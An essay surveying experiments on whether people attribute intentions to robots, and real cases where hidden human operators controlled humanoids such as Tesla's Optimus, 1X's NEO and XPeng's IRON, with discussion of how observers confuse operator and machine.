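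When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press seems to them to happen slightly later, closer to the tone, than when no tone follows. Psychologists take this as a sign that the person feels in control of the result. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, asking 34 people to watch a fast-moving clock hand and report when they had pressed a key, or when iCub had.

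The effect occurred in both cases. Their analysis implies a shift of about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and about 11 for iCub's. They call the shifts comparable because the difference fell just short of statistical significance, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that the shifts are equal. The shift for iCub was larger among people who had been more inclined to attribute intentions to robots in a questionnaire beforehand.

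Perceiving a clock hand is not a figure of speech, so this result suggests that what people say about robots is connected with something deeper than their choice of words. But the perception doesn't amount to a belief, since a person can jump at a shadow without thinking that anyone is there. Any participants who did believe that iCub had decided when to press the key were wrong, because its program picked a random moment each time.

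### Expecting a robot to act sensibly

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, raises a second objection, which would apply even if everyone answered sincerely. Datteri argues that the questionnaires test only whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot. Dennett's intentional stance also involves assuming that the robot will act rationally on them, so the questionnaires don't fully measure it.

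He uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for the kitchen when its battery is low. An observer may think it wants to recharge and that it believes the docking station is in the kitchen. She can predict that it will drive to the station only if she also assumes it will act sensibly on that desire. If she remembers leaving a bin in front of the station, she will go and move the bin.

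People could believe that a machine has desires without expecting it to act sensibly. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her, but still step back from the kerb because she doubts that it will do the sensible thing. People could also predict a thermostat's behaviour very well by saying that its goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, without thinking that it desires anything.

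Datteri's objection is especially important for intentions, because an intention is supposed to guide what one does, whereas someone could think that a robot was sad without expecting it to do anything in particular. If a visitor says that the museum's robot intends to show her the Egyptian gallery, but expects it to stand in front of a locked door all afternoon, she probably hasn't attributed much of an intention to it. She need not expect it to be perfectly rational. As Datteri notes, people often fail simple logic puzzles, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

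Levin's experiment with the two objects partly answers the objection, because participants have to predict what the robot will do. A participant who expects the robot to follow the object to its new place is assuming that the robot will act on its goal. She might still think of it as a sort of thermostat, so it would be better to ask her both what the robot will do and whether it wants anything.

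Marchesi and colleagues could have asked a similar question about how iCub would react if the screen went blank a few seconds before a film's climax. Someone who believed that iCub was following the story would expect it to look puzzled, or at least not delighted, while someone who thought it was running a programmed sequence would expect it to look delighted at the usual time. Before the films began, however, the best way to predict what iCub would say next was to think about what the experimenter wanted, since she chose when to play each sentence.

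## Robots whose operator is shown or described to the observer

The people who watched films with iCub did not know that an experimenter was choosing its greetings. Other psychologists have told observers that someone is controlling a robot, or let them watch the person do it. A museum visitor who learned about the technician with the lever would have a good reason to stop believing that the robot had intentions. Experiments can show whether people revise their opinion of a robot when they learn that someone is controlling it.

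### Sparky and the two buttons

Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, introduced 66 children aged four and five to Sparky, a robot made of a silver box on wheels with a head and eyes. Sparky stood between a red ball and a green ball. Half of the children saw it turn towards one ball, roll up to it, hit it and go back, then do the same with the other ball. The other half saw the same movements, but the experimenter first showed them a red button and a green button and explained that each made Sparky hit the ball of the same colour. She then pressed one of the buttons before each trip.

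A puppet then asked the children whether Sparky could see them, think, remember them and count to five. On average, children who had seen no buttons said yes to 59% of these questions, compared with 40% for children who had seen the buttons (p = .02, meaning that a difference this large would occur in about two in 100 such experiments if the buttons had no effect). The difference was reliable for only two of the individual questions, those about seeing and remembering.

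The buttons did not make children say no to everything. The puppet also asked whether Sparky was alive, got hungry and had a mommy, and the children said yes to 30% of these questions without the buttons and 23% with them, which is not a reliable difference. Their answers about whether Sparky was a machine with wires inside hardly changed either. Even the children who saw the buttons thought Sparky had far more of a mind than a television. When asked whether a television could see, think, remember and count, they said yes to about 11% of the questions.

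Neither group knew that a second experimenter was driving Sparky in both conditions and that the buttons did nothing. She had hidden in the next room before the children arrived and watched through a two-way mirror. So the first group's higher attributions rested on a false belief that Sparky was moving by itself. The children were still being reasonable, because they had no sign of an operator, and a robot that finds a ball by itself must have some way of detecting it.

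The children who saw the buttons were closer to the truth, but partly by luck. They correctly believed that a person was making Sparky move, but they had the wrong person. The puppet also asked the same questions about a human being, the second experimenter, who had by then come out and sat down near the robot. Nearly all the children agreed that she could see and remember, but they didn't know that she had just been controlling Sparky based on what she saw.

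Somanader and colleagues also asked the children whether Sparky had moved by himself or something else had made him move. Of the five-year-olds, 28 of 32 gave an answer that matched what they had seen, but only 18 of 34 four-year-olds did, about what guessing would produce. If a child in the first group had suspected that somebody next door was controlling the robot, the researchers would have marked that child's answer wrong.

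None of the questions was about whether Sparky meant to hit the ball. A button is also not obviously a reason to deny that a robot can see. The red button determined which ball Sparky would hit, but a robot might still have to find that ball and steer towards it. The children understood the button as more like the key marked "greet" than the lever, and a robot with such a key may do a good deal on its own.

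### Who knocked down the tower?

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot*, Lopez-Mobilia (2015) asked about purpose. In the first of two studies, 67 children aged five and seven met Robbie, a humanoid robot about two feet tall. For some children, an adult in the room held a controller connected to the robot by a green cable and said things like "I'm making Robbie stand up". For the others, there was no controller, and the adult only remarked that Robbie was standing up.

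The children then heard that another child had built a tower of blocks and was saving it to show to friends. Robbie walked over and knocked it down with a punch. The children rated whether Robbie had done this on purpose, from 0 ("no, not at all") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). They rated the act as less intentional with the controller than without it, with averages of 0.84 and 1.63 (p = .04), though this analysis covered only 49 of the children.

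They did not let Robbie off, however. Lopez-Mobilia asked separately about the robot and the adult: whether the fallen tower was their fault, whether they had been bad, and whether they should get in trouble. The average scores, on the same scale, were:

| What the children saw | Blame for Robbie | Blame for the adult |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Controller and cable | 1.60 | 1.68 |

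Seeing the controller made children blame the adult much more but the robot only slightly less. Of the 34 children who saw it, 27 blamed both. They may have blamed the adult more than they said, because several seemed reluctant to criticise a grown-up they had just met.

Some children who blamed Robbie for something he did not do on purpose may have meant only that his fist hit the tower, as someone might blame the wind for a broken window without thinking it should be punished. Others may have thought of Robbie as an accomplice who did something naughty because an adult made him. Among the children who saw the controller, those who thought Robbie could do things on purpose tended to blame him more, and those who thought Robbie could think tended to blame the adult less. We would expect this if some children saw two agents and others saw an agent and a tool, but with 34 children the evidence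 is thin.

Another possible explanation is that children divided the blame between the adult and the robot because of what the adult said. She announced that she was making Robbie stand up and walk, but in most sessions she said nothing when the robot hit the tower. An attentive child could reasonably have concluded that the adult had walked the robot to the tower and that the robot had done the rest. In some early sessions the adult did say that she was making the robot knock the tower over, but nobody recorded which children heard this.

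In the second study, the interviewer was the only adult in the room and secretly started Robbie's movements with a device hidden behind a clipboard. The interviewer then showed the children a recording of the tower's fall and said it was live. The seven-year-olds attributed much more of a mind to this Robbie than seven-year-olds in the first study had to the Robbie without a controller (1.96 against 1.09). The five-year-olds' scores were similar in both studies. Lopez-Mobilia suggests that the older children in the first study had noticed the adult sitting near the robot, even when she held nothing. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but it would make sense for older children to suspect that a nearby adult was involved in the robot's movements. Several of the older children in the second study asked how Robbie was moving by himself. At the end, they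 learned that he wasn't moving by himself and got to operate him.

### Friendlier and ruder

If adults reason like these children, they should attribute less to a robot when they believe somebody is operating it. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, expected this but found the opposite on one of their measures.

Crowell and colleagues showed 99 American students a video, about three and a half minutes long, in which a robot demonstrated what it could do and chatted with a student about college football. Some students saw a Nao, the same model as Robbie, and others saw a PeopleBot, which is about five feet tall and looks much less human. Beforehand, an experimenter read each student a story saying either that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted entirely by itself, or that a person was controlling it from another room. They paired each story with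 each robot equally often, so they could separate the effect of the story from the effect of the robot's appearance. Both robots had the same voice and followed the same script, even when students were told that the robot acted by itself.

The students then marked each adjective on a list as true or false of the robot. Ten adjectives described social qualities, five of them pleasant, such as "friendly" and "caring", and five unpleasant, such as "rude" and "impatient". Students who believed a person was controlling the robot marked more of these as true (p = .02). They also marked more personality words, such as "curious" and "disorganized", as true, but that difference was not reliable.

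Crowell and colleagues suggest that the students were really describing the person in the other room. Similarly, someone who calls a letter rude means that its writer was rude. If the students spoke about the robot in this way, that would explain why they attributed more human qualities to it when they believed it had an operator.

With the story, the students called the robot friendly more often and also rude more often, which supports this reading. If the story had only made the robot more likeable, they should have called it rude less often. A person behind the robot might be friendly or rude, and it would be hard to tell which from a few minutes of football, but a student who believes she is watching a program may think neither word applies.

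The suggestion would also explain why the students and the children seem to disagree. The children answered questions about what Sparky could do, while the students chose words for how the robot came across. An operator can make a robot friendly without giving it a memory, just as a writer can make a letter rude without giving it one. Someone could therefore consistently think that a remotely controlled robot is friendlier than an independent one but less able to remember people.

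But Crowell and colleagues thought of this explanation after seeing their results, and they had not asked the students anything about the operator. They also had no group that heard neither story, so they couldn't rule out that the story about the operator changed nothing and the story about artificial intelligence made students choose fewer human words by reminding them that they were looking at a computer.

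A second measure showed no effect of the story. The students ranked 14 adjectives from most to least applicable, half of them for human qualities such as "thoughtful" and half for ways of behaving such as "energetic". This counts only slightly against the result, because one word can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so a ranking can't register a general rise. (Surprisingly, the students found the human qualities more applicable to the PeopleBot than to the humanoid Nao, perhaps because the Nao looked like a toy.) Crowell and colleagues cite earlier studies with results similar to theirs, including one in which people found a remotely operated rescue robot warmer than an autonomous one. Still, one difference among several measures is limited evidence about how people see operators.

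### Eyes that a person may be moving

Believing in an operator changes people's nonverbal responses as well as what they say. As the iCub experiments showed, people identify a letter slightly faster when it appears where a robot has just looked. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, tested whether this advantage depends on what people believe controls the gaze. They used photographs of a woman's face and a robot's face, and changed only what they told participants about the faces.

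| What participants believed they were looking at | Picture | Advantage from the gaze |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Woman | 14 ms |
| A robot | Robot | 5 ms |
| A person (second experiment) | Woman | 14 ms |
| A robot whose eyes a person controlled | Robot | 15 ms |
| A mannequin | Woman | 4 ms |
| A robot (second experiment) | Robot | 4 ms |

When people believed that a person controlled a robot's eyes, a photograph of the robot directed their attention as strongly as a human face did. A photograph of a real woman directed their attention no more strongly than a robot's did if they believed she was a mannequin.

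Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues (2014), in *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information*, gave both descriptions of the robot to the same 28 volunteers, whereas the 2012 experiment had given them to different people. In one session, the volunteers read that a person's eye movements were being transferred to the robot's face in real time. In the other, they read that the eyes followed a program. The first description was false, because the researchers had made the pictures by shifting the eyes in a photograph with software. The volunteers responded 3 milliseconds faster if the letter appeared where the robot was looking, but only when they believed a person controlled its eyes.

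Electrodes on the scalp also showed that, about a tenth of a second after the letter appeared, the brain responded slightly more strongly to letters where the robot had looked, but only when people believed that a person was moving its eyes. This response came too early to result from deliberate thought. Both effects were very small, though the difference between the two sessions was statistically reliable for each.

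Özdem, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *Believing androids*, ran a similar experiment in a brain scanner. When the robot looked the wrong way, participants were slower and had more activity in the temporoparietal junction, which psychologists associate with thinking about other minds. The increase in activity was larger when participants believed that a person controlled the robot's eyes. This belief had no reliable effect on how fast they answered, whereas the other two studies found effects of 11 and about 4 milliseconds. The evidence for an effect on brain activity is firmer, because both studies that measured it found one.

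It is less clear whether the result is about the robot or its operator. Wykowska and colleagues interpret it to mean that people adopt the intentional stance towards the robot when they think a mind controls its gaze. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* similarly describes the belief as one about whether the behaviour comes from mental operations or a mindless algorithm. But those mental operations would be the operator's. If I believe that a robot's eyes are copying a person's eye movements, I can follow that person's gaze without thinking that the robot is looking at anything, just as I can follow a friend's gaze on a video call without thinking that my screen is.

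Wiese and colleagues come close to saying this themselves when they suggest that participants may have treated the robot as a representation of an agent, much as people understand characters in a film. The experiments are good evidence that believing in an operator quickly changes how people respond to a robot's body, but poor evidence that anyone attributed a mind to the robot. Even the effect of 4 or 5 milliseconds that remained when people believed they were looking at just a robot need not mean that they attributed a mind to it, since, as *Can the robot "see" what I see?* points out, arrows can also direct people's attention.

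Comparing a person with a program raises a further difficulty, because participants who read that the robot's eyes followed a program learned both that no person was involved and that the eyes were not responding to anything. Either could have weakened the effect. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) separated the two in a study where people played against human or computer opponents that either responded actively or passively followed a script. The brain areas associated with thinking about minds became active when people saw their opponent as intentional, whether it was a human or a computer. A robot whose program was said to watch the screen and choose where to look might therefore have directed people's attention better than one that followed a fixed pattern.

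People's beliefs about who controls a character can also be confounded with how well the interaction is going. *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions* describes a study in which participants tried to get an on-screen character to look where they were looking, then judged whether a person or a computer was controlling it. The controller was always a computer. A brain area involved in reward was more active when participants believed it was a person, but that belief was correlated with whether the character had followed their gaze, so they may simply have enjoyed succeeding. Wykowska and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding what each participant would believe and when.

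### The wizard behind the robot

The children who watched Sparky move without buttons were taking part in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants think is acting by itself. The method is named after the wizard in the story, who turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine behind a screen. Researchers often use it to study how people would respond to a robot that nobody can build yet, or that would break down too often.

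A Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden operator controls the robot, is a reasonable way to find out what people attribute to a robot they believe to be autonomous. But their attributions shouldn't be treated as evidence about robots. When a participant says that the robot wants to help her, she may well have detected the operator's real intention to help and mistakenly attributed it to the robot. So a high rate of attribution may show that people are good at noticing intentions but were misled about their source, and it doesn't show that they see intentions where there are none.

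The ratings also depend on how good the operator is. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), people did craft work with a robot that handed them things, sometimes under an operator's control and sometimes by itself. In the operated sessions, they rated the robot as more intelligent, trusted it more, and found the work more fluent (3.89 against 3.53). The operator had adapted the handovers to each person's preferences and way of working, which probably explains part of the difference. A company that tested only the operated version would therefore be measuring people's response to the operator's help as well as to the robot.

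Some participants may also suspect that a hidden person is operating the robot. Crowell and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to the possibility that people see the robot as a stand-in for a person, largely because the operator is supposed to be hidden. It would be hard to correct for such suspicions afterwards. Based on the students' responses, participants who guessed that there was an operator might call the robot friendlier, but based on the children's, they might think it less able to remember them. Researchers would have to ask participants what they suspected.

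Observers often can't tell from watching a robot whether a person or an AI is controlling it. Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026), in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, built a humanoid robot that either a person or a set of AI programs could control, with the same face and voice in both cases. They showed 50 people eight clips, each 5 to 40 seconds long, and asked them to rate who was in control on a scale from −10 for AI to 10 for a human. The average ratings for human-controlled and AI-controlled clips differed by only 0.34. Participants said they relied on timing, naturalness, and whether the gestures and expressions fitted the words. These cues are sensible, but they evidently didn't help much in clips this short.

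Even people who see an operator at the controls may be unable to tell whether the operator is controlling the robot. *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025) trained a program to imitate the way an operator drove a two-legged robot. People interacted with the robot for 30 seconds at a time and guessed whether the program or the operator was controlling it. During the program's turns, the operator pretended to work the controls. People took the program for the operator 46% of the time and the operator for the program 45% of the time, so their guesses were little better than chance. The program would not follow people outside the area that the tracking system covered, and a few of them noticed this clue.

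An observer can therefore miss a robot's operator or think someone is controlling it when they aren't. The first group of children saw no operator when there was one, and the people watching the two-legged robot saw somebody who looked busy with the controls but sometimes had no effect on the robot. If a technician sits beside the museum's robot with her hand on a lever, that is evidence that she is choosing its movements, but the lever may not be connected to anything.

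### Asking about the robot and the operator separately

Lopez-Mobilia asked the children whether Robbie had knocked down the tower on purpose, but not whether the adult had. Crowell and colleagues also asked only about the robot. Researchers need to ask about both the robot and its operator to find out whose intentions people have in mind.

*Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* (Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey that introduced people to either a very human-looking android or a small mechanical-looking robot, described as running on AI or as operated remotely by a person. Participants were asked how well "this robot" could understand 90 matters, such as the enjoyment of food. If a person is operating the robot, it isn't clear whether the question is about the machine or the operator, who has enjoyed food as the machine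 presumably never has. One participant may say yes because she is thinking of the operator, and another may say no because she is thinking of the machine, though they may believe exactly the same things about how the robot works.

The same ambiguity affects their main finding. Under all four descriptions, people who thought the robot had better senses also thought it understood more. This is easy to interpret when the robot is described as running by itself. When it has an operator, anyone who thinks of the operator while answering both sets of questions will give high ratings for sight, taste and the enjoyment of food, even if they believe the machine itself senses and understands nothing.

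*Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) asked clearer questions. Members of the public talked to each other through an android that one of them was operating. The people facing the android said whether its responses and behaviour felt human-like, and nearly 92% answered positively. A separate question asked whether the other person's emotions and intentions came through well, which makes clear whose intentions are meant. But people can find an android human-like without believing that it intends anything, so a third question, about the android's own intentions, would still be necessary. Li and colleagues asked who was in control, which people can answer without saying whether an AI in control would intend anything.

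Suppose researchers wanted to do this properly at the museum. They could play every visitor the same recording, in which the robot greets somebody by name and promises to show her the Egyptian gallery at three o'clock. Following Abu-Akel and colleagues, they would give four descriptions of what was behind it:

- a technician who decides what the robot says
- a technician who reads out a fixed script
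- a program that works out what to say
- a program that plays a fixed script

Each visitor would then answer whether the robot intended to keep the promise and whether anybody else did, and could say yes to both or to neither. If Crowell and colleagues are right about their students, visitors told about the technician who decides what to say should attribute the intention mainly to her, and less to the robot than visitors told about the program that works out what to say.

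Direct questions might still leave some doubt about what visitors mean, so the researchers could also ask for a prediction. They could tell visitors that the technician will go home at half past two and a colleague will take over the same robot, without any message passing between them, and then ask whether the robot will keep its promise at three. Visitors who think the promise was the technician's should expect the robot not to keep it, while those who expect it to turn up anyway must think that something in the machine has kept track of the plan. The researchers could also reverse the test by sending the technician to operate a different robot at the back door and asking whether that one will know about the Egyptian gallery.

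With a real robot, researchers could also test what visitors think when it steers round a pushchair by itself while the technician is busy talking through the robot. They could ask visitors, "Who meant to avoid the pushchair?" and compare the answers with the robot's records of which movements the technician chose. This would show how often visitors credit her with a decision she never made.

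## Humanoid robots with hidden operators at shows and in homes

Outside the laboratory, people have already talked to robots without knowing that somebody was operating them. On 10 October 2024, the carmaker Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio in Burbank, California, where its humanoid Optimus robots danced, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cites unnamed people familiar with the event, who said that Tesla employees oversaw many of these exchanges from another location. They said that people controlled some of the robots' abilities remotely, while AI controlled their walking.

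### What Tesla told its guests

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the crowd that Optimus could teach, babysit, walk a dog or serve drinks. "Whatever you can think of, it will do," he said. He did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks. He had asked for the robots about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to get their software ready.

Guests at Tesla's party could find out that humans were helping to control the robots by asking. One robot, apparently serving as a bartender, said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous" (Fortune, 2025). Robert Scoble, a technology enthusiast at the party, posted a video of a robot serving drinks and said that a human was "remote assisting" and that an engineer had told him AI did the walking, according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. A blog,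 The Ness (2024), noted that Tesla had not explicitly called the robots fully autonomous and that the operators apparently did not lie when guests asked them directly. People watching the webcast could not ask, and one viewer quoted in Entrepreneur's *'Not Yet Fully Autonomous'* realised that people were controlling the robots only when he saw the guests' videos afterwards.

The bartender's answer truthfully disclosed that a human was involved, but if an operator spoke those words, she was oddly describing herself as the robot's assistant. A guest who took the answer literally would still have believed that the robot itself was talking to her.

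### Three ways to be wrong about Optimus

Suppose an Optimus hands a guest a drink and jokes about her shoes while an employee operates it. She may believe that the robot is acting by itself, which is a mistake about control. She may also believe that a robot acting by itself intends what it does. If the robot has no intentions, that is a mistake about its mind, and she could make the same mistake about the robot's walking, which AI did control. She may also overlook the employee, a real agent who saw her shoes and thought of the joke.

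A guest can make one of these mistakes without the others. Someone who thinks Optimus is just playing back recordings doesn't realise that an employee is operating it, but doesn't credit the robot with a mind either. Another guest may hear that a human is "assisting" and picture a technician who watches for accidents. He knows there is an operator but doesn't realise he is talking to her.

Learning about the operator corrects the mistake about control but may do nothing about the mistake about the robot's mind. The guest may have reasoned like this:

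1. This robot is joking and serving drinks by itself.
2. A robot that can do these things by itself means to do them.
3. So this robot means to do them.

When she learns that an employee was operating Optimus, she has to give up the first statement, and with it her reason for believing the third, but she has learned nothing about the second. If she later meets a robot that does serve drinks by itself, she will draw the same conclusion again, and she may still be wrong.

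People could reason the same way from Musk's later statements. According to Fortune, he replied in October 2025 to a post showing Optimus practising martial arts, saying its movements were "AI, not tele-operated". If so, no operator chose the kicks, but it doesn't follow that Optimus intended them. People may miss this if they think of AI as the opposite of fakery.

Two months later, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. This was an accidental test of what the robot would do without its operator. The fall suggests that the robot depended on the connection, but not that the operator had been choosing everything it did. A robot that normally balances by itself could still fall if it suddenly lost a signal its software relied on.

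### What people at the party believed

It is much harder to find out what the guests believed than what the employees controlled. Nancy Tengler, who runs an investment firm, told her clients that Optimus "looked remarkably human", which describes its appearance and doesn't show that she thought it had intentions. Gene Munster, another investor, acknowledged the reports of remote control and said that he had been "fooled". He presumably meant that he hadn't realised people were controlling Optimus, since he didn't say he had thought it wanted anything. He still thought that the event gave a "window into the potential" of such products.

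The YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee was not fooled when he played charades with an Optimus. ITC.ua reports that he posted afterwards that this was either the greatest robotics demonstration ever or "MOSTLY remote operated by a human", with nothing in between. There was something in between, since the walking was autonomous, but he had good reason to suspect an operator. A robot that could follow charades at a party would have been astonishing in 2024, whereas a person could do it easily, so playing well was evidence of human control. Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of an operator now that makers build language models into their robots.

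These few people had reasons to post or to write to clients, and journalists picked the remarks that made a good story. Nobody interviewed the guests as they left, before they had heard about the operators. A guest who said the next day that he had known all along may have been right, or reading the news may have changed his memory. So the reports show that at least some people were mistaken about how the robots were controlled, but not how many, and they provide almost no evidence about whether anyone thought Optimus had intentions.

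TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports a poll on how readers felt about a home robot that people could control remotely and that learned from data in their homes. Of the 870 who chose to answer, out of nearly half a million followers, 409 were unsure about the data but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper, and 340 called it a total breach of privacy. The poll doesn't show whether readers thought the robot had intentions, since someone may object to a camera in her kitchen because she thinks a stranger is looking through it, because she thinks the robot is, or because she worries about where the recordings go.

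### NEO and its experts

The robot in that poll was NEO, a humanoid about 168 centimetres tall in a knitted suit. Its maker, 1X, began taking orders on 28 October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), told buyers that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. For any chore it didn't know, the owner could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it. 1X's product page, *NEO*, says the robot "works autonomously by default" and an expert can "remotely supervise" more complex tasks.

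The words "guide" and "supervise" understate the expert's role, which is closer to operating the robot directly. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, and moves the robot through the task. The owner has to schedule the session and then let the expert in by voice or phone. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners put rooms off limits. Owners can also operate NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, so when NEO hands a dinner guest a glass, the absent host may be controlling it.

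An owner who has read all this is unlikely to think that NEO always acts by itself. But if she takes "supervise" literally, she may think that NEO is folding a shirt while an employee watches, when the employee is actually controlling the robot.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested NEO before it went on sale. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. It did nothing by itself all day, as SlashGear also notes. Stern told her readers that NEO had a "human puppet master", yet she also wrote that it twisted its arm "attempting" to dance the Macarena. Only the operator wearing the headset could have been attempting to dance, and Stern obviously knew that, so her choice of verb is no evidence that she was confused.

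A remark by the filmmaker Jason Carman is harder to interpret. He hosted a remotely operated NEO for two days in September 2024, with engineers from 1X standing by, and it made him coffee and told him a dad joke. "He picked up the egg and handed it to me," Carman says in his video, quoted in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*. Crowell and colleagues suggested that people who call an operated robot friendly are really describing its operator. Carman may likewise have meant the operator, but "he" could also refer to the robot.

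In Stern's test, a person operated NEO through a day of chores. This gives fair reason to doubt its autonomy in other tasks, but doesn't show that it could do nothing by itself. The test convinced Daring Fireball's author that NEO was "not autonomous at all" and probably a scam, which goes beyond this evidence.

### NEO in late 2026

1X began producing NEO at a factory in California in April 2026. It said then that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to home testing within the company, and that customers would receive theirs later in the year (1X, 2026). In the autumn, smartmania.cz expected only some American customers to get a robot before the end of 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cautions that 1X's delivery dates are company plans and not evidence that many households have a NEO. The people who have publicly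 described NEO so far are therefore mostly journalists and invited hosts, who had been told more about the operators than an ordinary guest would be.

In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that lets NEO attempt tasks nobody has demonstrated to the robot. Given an instruction, the model generates a short video of how the task should look, then turns the video into movements. It takes about 12 seconds to compute 5 seconds of movement. 1X has used it to have NEO iron a shirt, water plants and scrub a plate. In a company statement, Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, called this the start of NEO's "ability to teach itself".

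Someone who had learned to distrust NEO because of the operators might hear that and conclude that NEO now has a mind of its own. The method does give them a little more evidence for this than a recorded gesture would. The video represents the ironed shirt before the ironing starts, and it guides the arm, as an intention does on the causal theory of action. But an intention also has to last, so if the shirt slides off and NEO irons the bare board, the video was only a pattern for its arm to follow. If NEO picks the shirt up and carries on, something in it has kept track of what the movement was for.

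### Operators who step in when a task is hard

Anyone who sees NEO handle a problem like that would first need to check who was in control, because companies bring in an operator for exactly the situations that would give the best evidence of whether a robot has intentions.

In November, Embodied AI (2026) unveiled a factory robot called AIR, which starts every new job under the control of a human operator. Software learns from recordings of the operator's work until the robot can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays available to take over when the robot meets something it hasn't seen before, such as a part that arrives upside down. A colleague who was told in the first week that a person runs AIR would be wrong by the fifth week, except during the few minutes at a time when the operator takes over.

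Suppose a robot does 95 out of 100 tasks by itself, and an operator takes over for the five it can't manage. Three of the robot's tasks and all five of the operator's involve a clever way round an obstacle, so the operator made five of the eight clever moves. An observer who knew that the robot was autonomous 95% of the time, and who remembered mainly the clever moves, would usually be crediting the robot with something a person had thought of.

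Such arrangements are common. Unitree, a Chinese maker, has told customers that its robots will need remote operation for most tasks so that they can learn, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026), citing figures from the consultancy IDC, reports that manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and that 69% went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centres that collect training data.

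Trials without an operator's help are better evidence of what a machine can do. In September 2026, the company Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted only if the robot finished the whole task. The rate was 9% for robots that hadn't been trained on Figure's data about human behaviour. An observer who thought that an employee in a headset had made the bed would be making the opposite mistake from Tesla's guests about who was in control, but she could still reasonably doubt that the robot had intended to make it. The result shows that the robots could apply what they had learned in new homes, which is some evidence of a state that adapts movements to a goal. However, the completion rate doesn't show how a robot dealt with problems along the way, such as a sheet that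 slipped.

### Telling people who is in control

NEO has rings of light where its ears would be, and they change colour while an expert is connected. This is a much better form of disclosure than having the robot explain only when somebody asks, but it depends on people knowing what the colour means. 1X calls the lights "Emotive Ear Rings" and also uses them to show information such as battery level and attention. The owner may have read about the colours, but a visiting neighbour who hasn't could easily think the ears changed colour because the robot was pleased to see her.

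Neither a light nor the word "assisted" shows which of the robot's actions are the operator's. Even a neighbour who knows what these signals mean learns only that a person is connected. NEO has a language model for conversation, and if it kept talking during a session, a program would be chatting with her while an employee folded the towels. At Tesla's party it was roughly the reverse, as operators interacted with the guests while AI controlled the robots' walking.

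The Robot Report argues that 1X would have to be upfront about when people are controlling its robots, mainly for privacy. This would also help observers avoid two of the mistakes, because they would know that the robot was not acting by itself and that there was somebody to thank or be careful in front of. It would not help them interpret what the robot did after the light went back to its usual colour. A notice reading "No operator connected" might even encourage people to believe that whatever the robot did next was its own idea.

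A rule requiring robots to announce that they are AI would mislead people when a human was operating the robot. If an operated Optimus joked with a guest and said "I am an AI", it would falsely attribute the operator's joke to an AI.

### Cutting open IRON

In November 2025, the Chinese carmaker XPeng unveiled a humanoid robot called IRON in Guangzhou. It crossed the stage so smoothly that people in the audience murmured that it was just a woman in a suit, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). Descartes had wondered the opposite, whether the hats and coats in the street might be hiding machines.

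They mistakenly supposed that a real agent was involved, but they didn't think that the machine itself had intentions, because they explained its human way of walking by the usual cause, a human being. Brownlee had reasoned in much the same way at Tesla's party and had been mostly right. The suspicion had some basis, since companies do use people to operate their robots. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* points out that videos of skilful humanoids often show machines that humans are guiding remotely.

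XPeng responded the next evening by switching IRON on in front of an audience and cutting open the covering of one leg to show the mechanical parts, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. Chief executive He Xiaopeng said that they had decided to do this only an hour beforehand and that he hoped it was "the last time we need to prove it's real". Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some people online still said the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg.

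A mechanical leg doesn't rule that out, but makes it very unlikely. Suppose that one in 1,000 performers who could have worn the suit had a suitable prosthetic leg, and that XPeng didn't choose its performer for having one. A mechanical leg would then be 1,000 times as likely if IRON was a robot as if a person was inside. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 99.9% sure that it was a robot. Someone who believed that XPeng had planned the trick would reject the second assumption, and would also have to see inside the chest to be convinced.

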